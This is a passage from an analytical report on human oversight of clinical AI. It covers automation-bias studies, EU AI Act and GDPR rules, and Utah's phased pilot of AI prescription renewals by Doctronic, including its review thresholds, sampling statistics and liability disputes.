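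Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, the people a hospital assigns to oversight need competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the manufacturer or distributor and the authorities. It must also keep the system's automatic logs for as long as suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for breast screening, since many missed cancers come to light only in the following two years.

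Neither article mentions caseload or protects a reviewer from penalties for disagreeing, although a court could interpret "necessary support" to cover both. Neither requires anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors. The Act requires separate verification by two competent people only for remote biometric identification, not for any medical use.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticise how the Act assigns responsibility for automation bias. The manufacturer must make overseers aware of the bias, but the hospital controls many of its causes, such as workload and fatigue. A manufacturer might think that a warning in the manual was enough to comply. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the law should require measures that make the bias less likely. They also warn that, because over-reliance is the only bias the Act names, manufacturers have a reason to design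 systems that encourage people to reject outputs too often.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Experiments suggest that a warning would not be enough. In 2023 Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. In fact the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results by experience:

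| Radiologist's experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was correct | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions and replaced 17.7% of the correct ones with wrong answers. By the break-even formula, their review would reduce errors only if the software were wrong in more than 28% of cases. For the inexperienced group, the threshold is about 51%. The threshold would probably be much lower in real screening, because a radiologist can choose the wrong BI-RADS category and still make the right decision about recalling the woman. A hospital is also unlikely to buy software that is wrong as often as this one was. Since correct suggestions may have helped the radiologists, the drop in their accuracy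 when suggestions were wrong does not show how much worse they did than they would have done alone.

*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching* compared participants' X-ray readings before and after they saw AI feedback. Correct feedback raised accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, and wrong feedback lowered it by 4.8 points (9.6 among students). In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians diagnosed 62.5% of cases correctly when the software was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. Their confidence did not follow the software's accuracy, so asking reviewers how confident they are would not reveal which outputs need a second look.

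When language models give wrong advice, they give it in fluent prose. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial in which 44 physicians worked through six invented cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT. One group received suggestions without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into some of the suggestions. About 70% of participants consulted the model. Those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning, although every participant had completed a 20-hour course on AI. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it did not eliminate it.

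Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, found that citations, which are meant to help readers check a claim, often made wrong advice more persuasive. They asked 46 physicians to answer dermatology questions, then showed them a model's answer with its sources. The physicians judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. The study did not randomise the physicians. Across 736 pairs of first and final answers, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In 48 cases the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did.

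Harm was much rarer in a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists reviewed lung cases with and without software assistance. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that accuracy fell in 0.6% of observations after the pathologists saw the software's output, including 0.2% in which they adopted a wrong output. But these are shares of all observations, including the many in which the software was right. The dermatologists' results also look mild when counted this way. They abandoned a correct answer for the model's wrong one 17 times, which is 35% of the 48 cases where that could happen but only 2.3% of all 736. The 35% measures how readily reviewers gave up a correct answer when the model was wrong, while the 2.3% indicates the harm to expect from a system that is wrong about as often. Comparing such studies therefore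 requires checking which of these measures each one reports.

### Clinicians who reject correct advice

The same physicians more often made the opposite mistake of not adopting the model's answer when it was right. In 171 cases their first answer was wrong and the model's was right, and in 61 of these they did not adopt the model's answer. Chanda and colleagues' counts imply that the model was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%, while the physicians' final answers were right in 608. Accepting the model's answer every time would have given 36 more correct answers.

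*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 50 physicians in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians with only conventional resources. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises two later randomised trials. In one, physicians with GPT-4 managed patients better than those without it, but they took longer and did not reliably outperform the model alone. In the other, by Everett and colleagues (2026), collaboration with AI improved diagnosis but had no clear advantage over AI alone.

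The Dutch authority calls this tendency algorithmic aversion and notes that it occurs even when people know the algorithm is more accurate. This aversion may explain why reviewers overturned so many of DERM's proposed discharges, although dermatologists also have good reasons to be careful about cancer.

These trials are weaker evidence against reviewers than they look. A written case contains the facts that matter, already selected and ordered, so the physician has almost nothing to add. In a clinic, someone has to notice that the patient is pale or that she hesitates before answering a question about her drinking. The dermatologists had no patient to examine, so they lacked the independent information that makes a reviewer useful. The results do count against similar arrangements, such as having a remote doctor approve a program's recommendations from the same electronic record the program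 used.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* distinguishes three standards for effective oversight. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is stricter, and the strictest is synergy, in which the person and system together do better than either alone. The trials with language models mostly fell short of synergy. A hospital may not need synergy if the reviewer's main job is to take over when the software fails, but it should not then claim that the reviewer makes every decision more accurate.

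### Loss of skill after routine use

A person expected to take over from a machine has to remain able to do the work. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that designers automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that the machine is doing it well.

The most discussed medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, a camera examination of the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detecting software at the end of 2021. They compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of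 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Dependence on the software is the most obvious explanation for the fall in detection, but the study cannot confirm it because the two periods were not randomised and other things changed between them. The centres performed 1,382 colonoscopies in the later period, including those with the software, compared with 795 in the earlier one, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. Even with the software, they found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could explain that result more easily than a loss of skill. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though they might get out of the habit of searching as carefully. All 19 doctors in the study were experienced,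 so it cannot show what happens to trainees who learn with the software from the start.

A hospital can guard against the risk without waiting for better evidence. The Dutch authority suggests regularly giving reviewers cases to decide without the algorithm. If the software helps find cancers, withholding it would harm some patients. Practising on old scans with known outcomes would avoid this and also show whether reviewers' unaided performance is falling.

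### Remedies and the evidence for them

One remedy is to have reviewers record a judgement before they see the model's output. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which both lay people and physicians deferred more to a model when they saw its recommendation first. The EDPS recommends doing this when time allows. It is not a complete protection. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians recorded an answer before they saw the model's, but those who trusted its citations still gave up most of their correct answers. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians did better with the model than with conventional resources, whether it gave the first opinion or the second. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 controlled trial by Sherbino and others, which found that "cognitive forcing", meaning techniques that make doctors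 stop and reconsider, did not reduce diagnostic bias.

Judging first also leaves a useful record. If the hospital stores the reviewer's first answer, the software's output and her final answer, it can later count how often each was right. Because she has to do the whole task herself, though, the software saves her little time. That may be acceptable for mammograms, but it would remove the reason for automating a million prescription renewals.

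The evidence is better for showing reviewers how uncertain an output is. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomised 72 physicians with training in AI. All assessed six cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group was also told ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. It scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

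The trial cannot separate the effect of the general accuracy figure from that of the traffic light. The researchers derived the light from three other language models, so physicians in effect received further opinions on each answer as well as a signal of doubt. If all the models made the same mistake, the light could be green beside a wrong recommendation, and a reviewer might then trust that recommendation more than if there had been no light.

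Explanations have a worse record than uncertainty cues. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients described to them. They were less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also summarises, visual explanations did not remove the harm from systematically biased advice. A clinician can still use an explanation to see which facts the software used and notice if one is missing, but the explanation is poor evidence that the answer is right.

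The practice of testing reviewers with planted errors comes from other fields. Security staff who screen X-ray images use software that inserts fictional threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells staff whether they spotted each one. The Dutch authority proposes a similar method called "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately introduces misleading data or outputs and checks that reviewers notice. The EDPS reports that exposing people to failures during training can reduce automation bias. It is less clear whether planted errors make clinicians safer in daily work, because the experiments with wrong advice measured how clinicians respond to errors, not whether repeated testing improves their responses. A hospital that tries this should use old cases and make sure that no planted output can enter a patient's record. It also needs to mix in correct outputs, or staff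 will learn to pass by rejecting everything.

The evidence for limiting caseload is mostly indirect. Laux and Ruschemeier list workload among the known causes of automation bias, and the EDPS cites research from aviation suggesting that time pressure makes it worse. None of the trials described here tested a maximum number of cases. Until one does, a hospital can set a limit by measuring how long a careful review takes. If it takes four minutes and a pharmacist spends six hours a day on reviews, she can handle 90 cases. If 300 arrive, she would have only 72 seconds for each, so the hospital can employ more pharmacists or send her only the cases most likely to contain errors.

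### How to tell that review is failing

An override rate near zero is the sign that people usually look for first. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, and the EDPS considers this a reason to question how independent their judgement was. It may be, but the figure alone cannot settle the matter. With the symbols used earlier, the override rate is

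*p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*,

where *p* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors that the reviewer corrects and *f* the share of correct outputs that she overturns. Many combinations of the three give the same result. Suppose that two reviewers each receive 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, and each overrides 50. One of them overrides exactly the wrong ones and leaves no errors. The other catches five errors and overturns 45 correct outputs, so that 90 patients end up with a wrong result instead of 50. Both have an override rate of 5%.

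A hospital can interpret a very low override rate once it knows how often the system is wrong. If the system errs in 5% of cases and the reviewer overrides 0.1%, she catches at most one error in fifty. If it errs in only 0.1% of cases, the same override rate could mean that she catches every error. The Dutch authority therefore treats the rate as a starting point for investigation. The hospital then needs an independent estimate of the error rate, for example from specialists who reread a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output or the reviewer's decision.

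Very short review times are harder to explain away. Nobody can study a chest scan and the patient's history in five seconds, and complaints about insurers' denials also centre on decisions made in seconds. Average times can hide such reviews because a few long ones offset many very short ones. More useful measures are the length of the shortest reviews, whether the reviewer opened the images, and whether she spends longer on difficult cases. Even a long review may be poor, and some quick ones are adequate, such as when a pharmacist checks that a patient has recent, normal test results.

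Missed test errors are the most direct evidence, since they measure *c* itself, but small tests are unreliable. A reviewer who catches 10 of 20 planted errors might have a true detection rate from about 27% to 73%. If she catches 50 of 100, the range narrows to between 40% and 60%. A hospital that wants a result within a few months will usually have to pool the tests of a whole department, which gives enough data to judge the review arrangement but not individual reviewers. The planted errors must also resemble real ones. A pharmacist who catches most planted ten-fold overdoses may still miss a dose that is slightly too high for a patient with failing kidneys.

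Measuring reviewers' performance can make their reviews worse. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring may make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm openly. The Polish advisers became less willing to do so once they knew that somebody would check their changes. A hospital that ranks its radiologists by how often they agree with the software will get more agreement, whether or not patients benefit. If a department misses half of its planted errors, the useful response is to examine its caseload, its screens and the information it receives before blaming anyone.

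## Withdrawing human review in stages: AI prescription renewals in Utah

Before a health service stops having physicians check a program's decisions, it needs evidence that the program is safe enough without that check. It can get this evidence by comparing the program's decisions with physicians' decisions while the physicians can still stop a mistake. Utah is trying this with prescription renewals. Under an October 2025 agreement, software from the company Doctronic can renew prescriptions, with physicians reviewing every renewal at first and only a small sample in the final stage.

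The software began renewing prescriptions that December, according to The Salt Lake Tribune (2026), and most people first heard of it in January. A renewal costs the patient $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

### The rules that Utah set aside

Utah law lets only licensed professionals prescribe. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can set aside a rule like this for one company for a limited time, to learn whether the rule should change. The office's terms for Doctronic are in the *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite the word "draft" in the title.

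In the agreement, the state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for authorising renewals without a licence. It gives similar protection to any physician who serves only as the named prescriber for a renewal and has no direct contact with the patient. The company is also exempt from the requirement, which normally applies to telehealth providers in Utah, to keep a medical record for each patient and give the patient access to it.

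Other laws still apply, including those on privacy and the patient's right to sue. The company must obtain any federal permission itself. Its executives would not tell reporters whether they had asked the FDA for it, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Software that renews a prescription by itself does not fit the FDA's exemption for decision support, but the agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

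There was little direct evidence about renewals before the pilot. Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which the software's main diagnosis matched the clinicians' in 81% of cases and its treatment plan matched theirs in 99.2%. Two of the company's founders co-wrote the study. Diagnosing a new complaint also differs from deciding whether an old prescription is still right, so the study was of little use for estimating how often the software would renew a drug wrongly.

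### From the request to the pharmacy

The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug or change a dose. The agreement lists 192 drugs, many for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, along with contraceptives, painkillers and vitamins. It excludes controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out injected drugs. Some listed drugs are still risky. Apixaban and rivaroxaban prevent blood clots but can cause serious bleeding, and flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeats, can cause dangerous heart rhythms. The state later removed flecainide and a headache remedy containing butalbital, which leaves 190.

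A patient creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company. She then photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software checks that the name is hers. Next it looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national network with records of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician. Otherwise the chatbot asks about her condition, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If her answers fit clinical guidelines, the renewal can go to her pharmacy.

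A case can reach a physician by three routes. The software must escalate the case if the information conflicts, the case is complex or the patient may be having complications from the drug. A pharmacist, who can see that the renewal came from an AI system, can send it to a Doctronic physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point, and the website must show her this option throughout. Before she starts, she must be told that she is dealing with AI and must consent to take part.

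This gives her more choice than patients usually have when a hospital uses software in the background. But if the software cannot confirm her identity or read the label at the start of the process, the agreement provides only an email address for technical support, though she may need a physician more if she is about to run out of tablets.

### The three phases and what the 250 counts

The original agreement reduces human review in three phases. Reviewers first check renewals before they are issued, then audit every renewal afterward, and finally audit only a sample.

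| Phase | Cases in the original agreement | Physicians' review | Benchmarks introduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 patients | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with physicians, successful transmission |
| 2 | Next 1,000 patients | Every renewal, after it reaches the pharmacy | How often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, with further quarterly and annual reviews | Patient satisfaction, time taken |

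Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires physicians to review every case in that phase.

Accounts also differ on whether the first threshold is 250 patients in total or 250 cases for each type of drug, because the rule was amended. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the pilot used to advance after 250 filled prescriptions in total, but each medication group now advances separately after 250 of its own. The current rule counts prescriptions, whereas the signed text counted patients. Doctronic reports that many patients come back immediately to renew a second or third drug, so the two counts can differ considerably.

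The amendment makes the test much stronger because, with a single total, 250 renewals of common blood pressure and cholesterol drugs could have moved blood thinners to the next stage as well. The office does not define the groups in its answers. If they match the nine classes in the drug list, physicians will have to review at least 2,250 filled prescriptions before every class reaches the next stage. Nonalgorithmic reports that the requirement for that stage, in which physicians review 1,000 requests afterwards, also applies to each group.

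A more serious weakness is that the agreement names benchmarks but sets no minimum results. It requires Doctronic to report how often physicians agree with the software, but not to reach any particular rate. As written, phase one ends after 250 patients regardless of how well the software has done. The state has since made clear that the office must approve each group's move to phase two. This is an important safeguard, but neither the company nor the public can tell in advance what result would justify approval.

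Some of the benchmarks are also poor measures of safety. The share of requests approved rises if the software starts missing reasons to refuse them. Patients may be very satisfied with a fast renewal of a drug they should have stopped taking.

Utah has set numerical requirements for newer pilots, but they do not apply to Doctronic. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reported in October that the state had approved three more pilots, all of which could eventually run without human review. For pilots in which software diagnoses and treats a condition, such as one for mild acne, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy describes a first stage in which two independent physicians approve every prescription. The company can apply to move to the next stage only if physicians and software agree in at least 95% of cases and the software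 has missed none of the conditions that should make it stop. A serious adverse event brings back full physician review.

### Results from January to September 2026

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a physician. Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic's own physicians did the reviews and that the sample was small.

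The same reviews produced two figures for how often physicians agreed with a recommended renewal, 91% and 97%. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician approved 91 and asked for more information about the other nine. A second physician then looked at those nine and approved about six. The 97% figure therefore counts a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it.

The higher figure favors Doctronic because only the disputed renewals got a second opinion. A second physician might also have objected to some of the 91 that the first one approved. Under the 95% rule for the newer pilots, Doctronic would fail at 91% but pass with the higher figure, so a pass mark is of little use unless the agreement also defines how to calculate the rate. The 91% figure is the fairer comparison with ordinary care, since a single physician normally decides on a renewal. But physicians also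 disagree with each other, and a request for more information does not prove that the renewal was wrong.

Neither rate shows whether the software had enough information, because the physicians judged the renewals on what the chatbot had gathered.

When the software escalated a case for clinical reasons instead of renewing the prescription, physicians considered this appropriate 69% of the time and overly cautious the other 31%. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. This would spare some patients a delay, but it would also change the software that the physicians had been testing. The agreement provides for regular updates and does not require the count of 250 to restart after one. A regulator should restart the count after any change that affects which renewals the software approves, so that the count reflects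 the version in use.

The Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained later data, which the radio station KUER published in October. According to Nonalgorithmic's summary, patients made 2,317 requests from January to September 2026, and the AI completed fewer than 600. That is about a quarter, far below the 72% in the earlier results. The rates may differ because the 72% covers only cases in which the software reached a decision, while the 2,317 requests include some that patients abandoned or that failed an identity check, but this is a guess.

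In 13 of the reviewed renewals, both physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern. If all 13 were among the fewer than 600 renewals the AI completed, physicians jointly rejected more than 2% of them, which is consistent with the 3% that neither physician approved in the first five months. In phase one, a physician can stop a renewal before the patient receives the drug, so these percentages don't measure harm. An early update from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents and rated the disagreements up to then as "minor-to-moderate" risk at worst. It also mentioned an outside test that found vulnerabilities when people deliberately tried to misuse the system.

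Doctronic has also reported no adverse events, but the agreement requires it to report only the harm it learns of. A patient who faints from too much blood pressure medicine may tell an emergency department but not the company. Ten volunteer clinicians are now reviewing the company's figures for the state.

The pilot still appears to be in phase one. Fierce Healthcare placed it there seven months after it began, although *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported in July that the company expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. The pilot as a whole is also unlikely to have moved on, because the AI had completed fewer than 600 renewals by the end of September. If only those renewals count towards the threshold of 250 per medication group, at most two groups could have reached it. The first 12-month term ended in October, but the state seems to have extended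 the pilot, since Nonalgorithmic still described the service as available in November.

### What a run of correct renewals can prove

Suppose that physicians review 250 renewals and find no errors. The true error rate could still be above zero, because the software may have been lucky. If the true rate is *r*, the chance of seeing no errors in 250 independent cases is

(1 − *r*)^250.

If the AI's true error rate were 1.2%, the chance of seeing no errors in 250 renewals would be about 5%. By the usual statistical standard, 250 correct renewals therefore rule out only error rates above about 1.2%. With 1,000 correct renewals, the limit falls to about 0.3%. Dividing three by the number of cases gives a quick approximation of this limit.

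In a service that renews a million prescriptions a year, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 12,000 wrong renewals, and even 0.3% would mean 3,000. To rule out a rate above 0.1%, physicians would have to review about 3,000 renewals without finding an error. Doctronic's software completed fewer than 67 renewals a month between January and September. At that pace, reaching 3,000 would take almost four years, and Utah's program limits pilots to three.

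The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every error. If they notice only half, the true error rate could be about 2.4% even after 250 renewals without a known error. They may well miss half if they see the software's recommendation first or rely on the same incomplete history as the software.

Testing each medication group separately reduces the problem of common drugs dominating the sample, but doesn't eliminate it. The heart and blood pressure group contains dozens of drugs, and its 250 renewals could include many for the most common drugs and none for the rarest, so the result would apply only to the common ones. A stricter scheme would require a minimum number of renewals for each drug that can cause serious harm.

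Doctronic already has 13 joint objections on record, and it would be useful for the state to know what they were about. If the software renewed drugs at slightly outdated doses, the company may be able to fix the fault and test it again. But 13 patients with undetected bleeding would be a reason to keep physicians reviewing blood thinner renewals, whatever the overall rate.

### What monthly sampling would find

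In phase three, physicians would review 5–10% of renewals each month. Suppose that 1,000 renewals in a month include five errors. A random sample of 100 misses any one error about 90% of the time, so the chance of missing all five is about

0.9^5 = 0.59.

The 10% sample finds at least one error about 41% of the time, and a 5% sample about 23% of the time. Over six months at the same error rate, the 10% sample would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error, but by then there would have been 30 errors, and the physicians would have seen three of them on average.

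A 10% sample of the same cases would on average have included about one of the 13 disputed renewals, and there is about a 25% chance that it would have included none. Physicians could stop all 13 in phase one, but in phase three most of those patients would have received the drug.

A percentage is also a poor way to set sample size. At the recent rate of fewer than 67 completed renewals a month, a 10% sample would be six or seven cases, too few to reveal anything but a gross fault. If the service grew to 100,000 renewals a month, even a 5% sample would be 5,000 cases, which is more than physicians need to detect a common fault and would take a lot of their time to review. A better method is to choose the error rate that would require action and calculate how many cases are needed to detect it.

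Physicians can also find more errors with the same effort by concentrating on renewals where errors are more likely. In an invented example, 100 of the 1,000 renewals are for blood thinners and contain four of the five errors. Reviewing all 100 would find those four, if physicians recognise them, whereas a random sample of 100 would find half an error on average. Physicians could also focus on renewals processed by newly updated software and those for patients with incomplete records. They would still need a small random sample of the rest, in case errors occur where nobody expects them.

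The speed of the response to a fault also matters. The agreement lets the state end the pilot at any time, but it does not specify how many errors would bring back human review of every renewal.

### The licensing board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in a letter to the state that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, which called for immediate suspension. They objected to automatic renewal of drugs that can have side effects or interact with other drugs. In June the American College of Physicians argued that a renewal request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse or needs a test, and that this chance is lost when a renewal is approved without a physician.

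The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the heads of the division and the AI office said that a physician still reviewed every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that medical professionals had examined the plan before launch and that the board's role was advisory. They promised that phase two would begin only after the software had proved consistently safe in phase one.

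This is a good reason not to suspend phase one. Stopping it would have ended the collection of evidence without protecting anyone from unreviewed renewals, which begin only in phase two. But the board mainly feared those unreviewed renewals, and the reply gave no error rate at which the state would refuse to move to phase two.

They also disagreed about who should judge. Perrone reported that the five people overseeing the program were AI specialists and that none was a doctor. The state has since set up a working group with the board, and says it consults the group and outside clinicians before approving new pilots. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania, who criticised the state's approach in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* (Bressman, 2026), told Perrone that the state had in effect given a medical licence to something that is not human. He does not oppose AI prescribing,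 but wants it to meet standards as rigorous as those for physicians.

### The dispute over health records

Critics also objected that the software can renew a prescription without the patient's health record. Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but it does not reliably show blood pressure, kidney function or a doctor's note to stop one of those drugs. For the sixty-year-old woman with high blood pressure, the missing kidney test may matter most. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Jaiswal and colleagues wrote that "rules cannot escalate on data the system does not see", as Nonalgorithmic reports. The chatbot can ask about recent tests, but then the decision depends on the patient's memory.

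The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, considers three options and recommends the second. The state could require Doctronic to retrieve the record or hold a free video appointment before renewing a prescription. It could require the company to recommend one of these steps and note why a patient declines. Or it could leave the rules unchanged.

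Its main argument is that ordinary renewals often involve no better information. Clinicians approve them in batches without looking closely at recent tests, telehealth doctors often have no earlier records, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file. Requiring a record would also exclude some of the people the pilot is meant to help, since by one estimate 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider.

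These comparisons are partly fair, since the alternative may be a rushed signature or no medicine. However, an emergency refill covers a short gap, while Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90 days. The office concedes that up-to-date records matter most for long-term illness, and that the other settings usually provide something to compensate, such as a physical examination or a pharmacist who knows the patient.

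The office's second, weaker argument is that records would add little safety because the drug list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. But the list includes the thyroid hormone levothyroxine and the heart failure drug sacubitril-valsartan, which both need blood tests for safe use. The same memorandum proposes current laboratory results as a condition for renewing three drugs that prevent blood clots, and a blood test for patients taking the diuretic chlorthalidone.

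Those conditions are more useful than a single rule for the whole program. For drugs that prevent clots, the office proposed asking patients about bleeding before each renewal and escalating any worrying answer. It also proposed limiting the first supply to 30 days and requiring a physician visit at about 90 days, followed by a physician's review every six months. For short courses of steroids, it proposed banning automatic renewal. Human review could then end for a patient's allergy tablets and continue for her blood thinner, even though the same software handles both.

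### Who is liable for a wrong renewal

If a physician renews the wrong drug, the patient knows whom to complain about, but if Doctronic does, those who might be responsible include the company, the physician named on the prescription and the pharmacist. Courts have heard few cases that could settle how they share liability, as Michelle Mello explains in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*. She considers most of the drugs low-risk but warns that approving one use of AI can quickly lead to much wider use.

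Utah maintains that someone is always responsible. Every renewal carries a licensed physician's name, patients keep their right to sue, and the company must either carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also says these physicians' licensing standards are "untouched". That claim is hard to reconcile with the agreement, in which the licensing division promises not to enforce several of its conduct rules against a physician who merely lends his name to a renewal. He may never see the case, so his name on the label is not enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

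Doctronic's terms of service made it harder to bring a claim against the company. When the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reviewed them, the terms disclaimed liability for malpractice, denied any doctor–patient relationship, and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In May the office proposed removing the malpractice disclaimer and exempting renewals from the other two terms. At the end of August, according to Nonalgorithmic, Jaiswal and colleagues still reported a cap on damages and a clause that sends disputes to individual arbitration. The state now says that participating companies may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

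To make a claim, a patient would also need to know what she told the chatbot, what Surescripts returned and which rule allowed the renewal. The agreement requires Doctronic to log every decision point and keep the log available for review, but exempts the company from giving her a medical record.

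## The legal right to refuse or to have human review in Europe and the United Kingdom

Utah's agreement with Doctronic requires that patients consent before the company's software handles a renewal and that they can ask for a physician at any point. Patients in Europe rely mainly on a general law about personal data. Van Kolfschooten (2024), in *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right*, found that neither EU law nor the Council of Europe's human rights law gives patients a specific right to refuse automated medical decisions. Patients can refuse treatment, including an operation by an autonomous robot, but they are not entitled to the same treatment without AI. If the hospital has no alternative, patients who refuse go without the treatment.

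The closest substitute is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It covers any kind of automated processing of personal data, so it can apply to a renewal program that follows simple written rules, even if the AI Act does not.

### The tests in Article 22

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to certain decisions that software makes alone. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case, that the article prohibits such decisions in principle. A hospital that makes one without a valid exception therefore breaks the law even if the patient never objects.

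Five questions determine whether a medical use is lawful:

1. Is there a decision about an individual?
2. Is it based solely on automated processing?
3. Does it have legal effects on the person, or affect them similarly significantly?
4. Does one of the exceptions apply?
5. If the decision uses health data, does it meet the extra conditions?

Article 22 applies only if the answers to the first three questions are all yes. In that case, the decision is lawful only if the last two answers are also yes.

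The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU interprets the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. On this interpretation, finding no disease in a retinal photograph would be a decision, just as finding disease would be.

European data protection authorities treat a decision as "solely" automated unless someone with the competence and authority to change the result is meaningfully involved. Under a literal reading, a hospital could avoid the article by involving anyone at all. The meaningful involvement must occur in each decision, not just in the system in general. Van Kolfschooten describes diagnostic software that shows a clinician only the borderline images. A patient whose image the clinician never sees has had a solely automated decision, even though the clinic employs people to review others.

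Auditing a sample later does not change this, because the decision has already taken effect. Two of the forms of oversight suggested earlier, auditing routine prescription renewals and auditing the retinal photographs that software clears, may therefore need an Article 22 exception in Europe, depending on how significantly the decision affects the patient. Van Kolfschooten argues that a skin cancer diagnosis is significant enough to qualify whether it is right or wrong, since later treatment depends on it. The case is weaker for renewing a stable patient's usual tablets than for refusing the renewal and leaving her without treatment.

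The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Even where an exception applies, Article 22(4) bars decisions based on health data unless the patient has explicitly consented to that use of the data, or the use is necessary for a substantial public interest under a proportionate law. In either case, suitable safeguards must be in place.

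| Exception | Extra condition for health data | What this could mean in medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary for a contract | Explicit consent, or a law serving a substantial public interest | An online clinic cannot rely on its contract alone when software decides on a prescription |
| Authorised by law | The same | A statute could let software clear normal photographs in a national eye screening programme |
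| Explicit consent | The consent must also cover the use of the health data | A patient agrees that software alone may assess her skin lesion |

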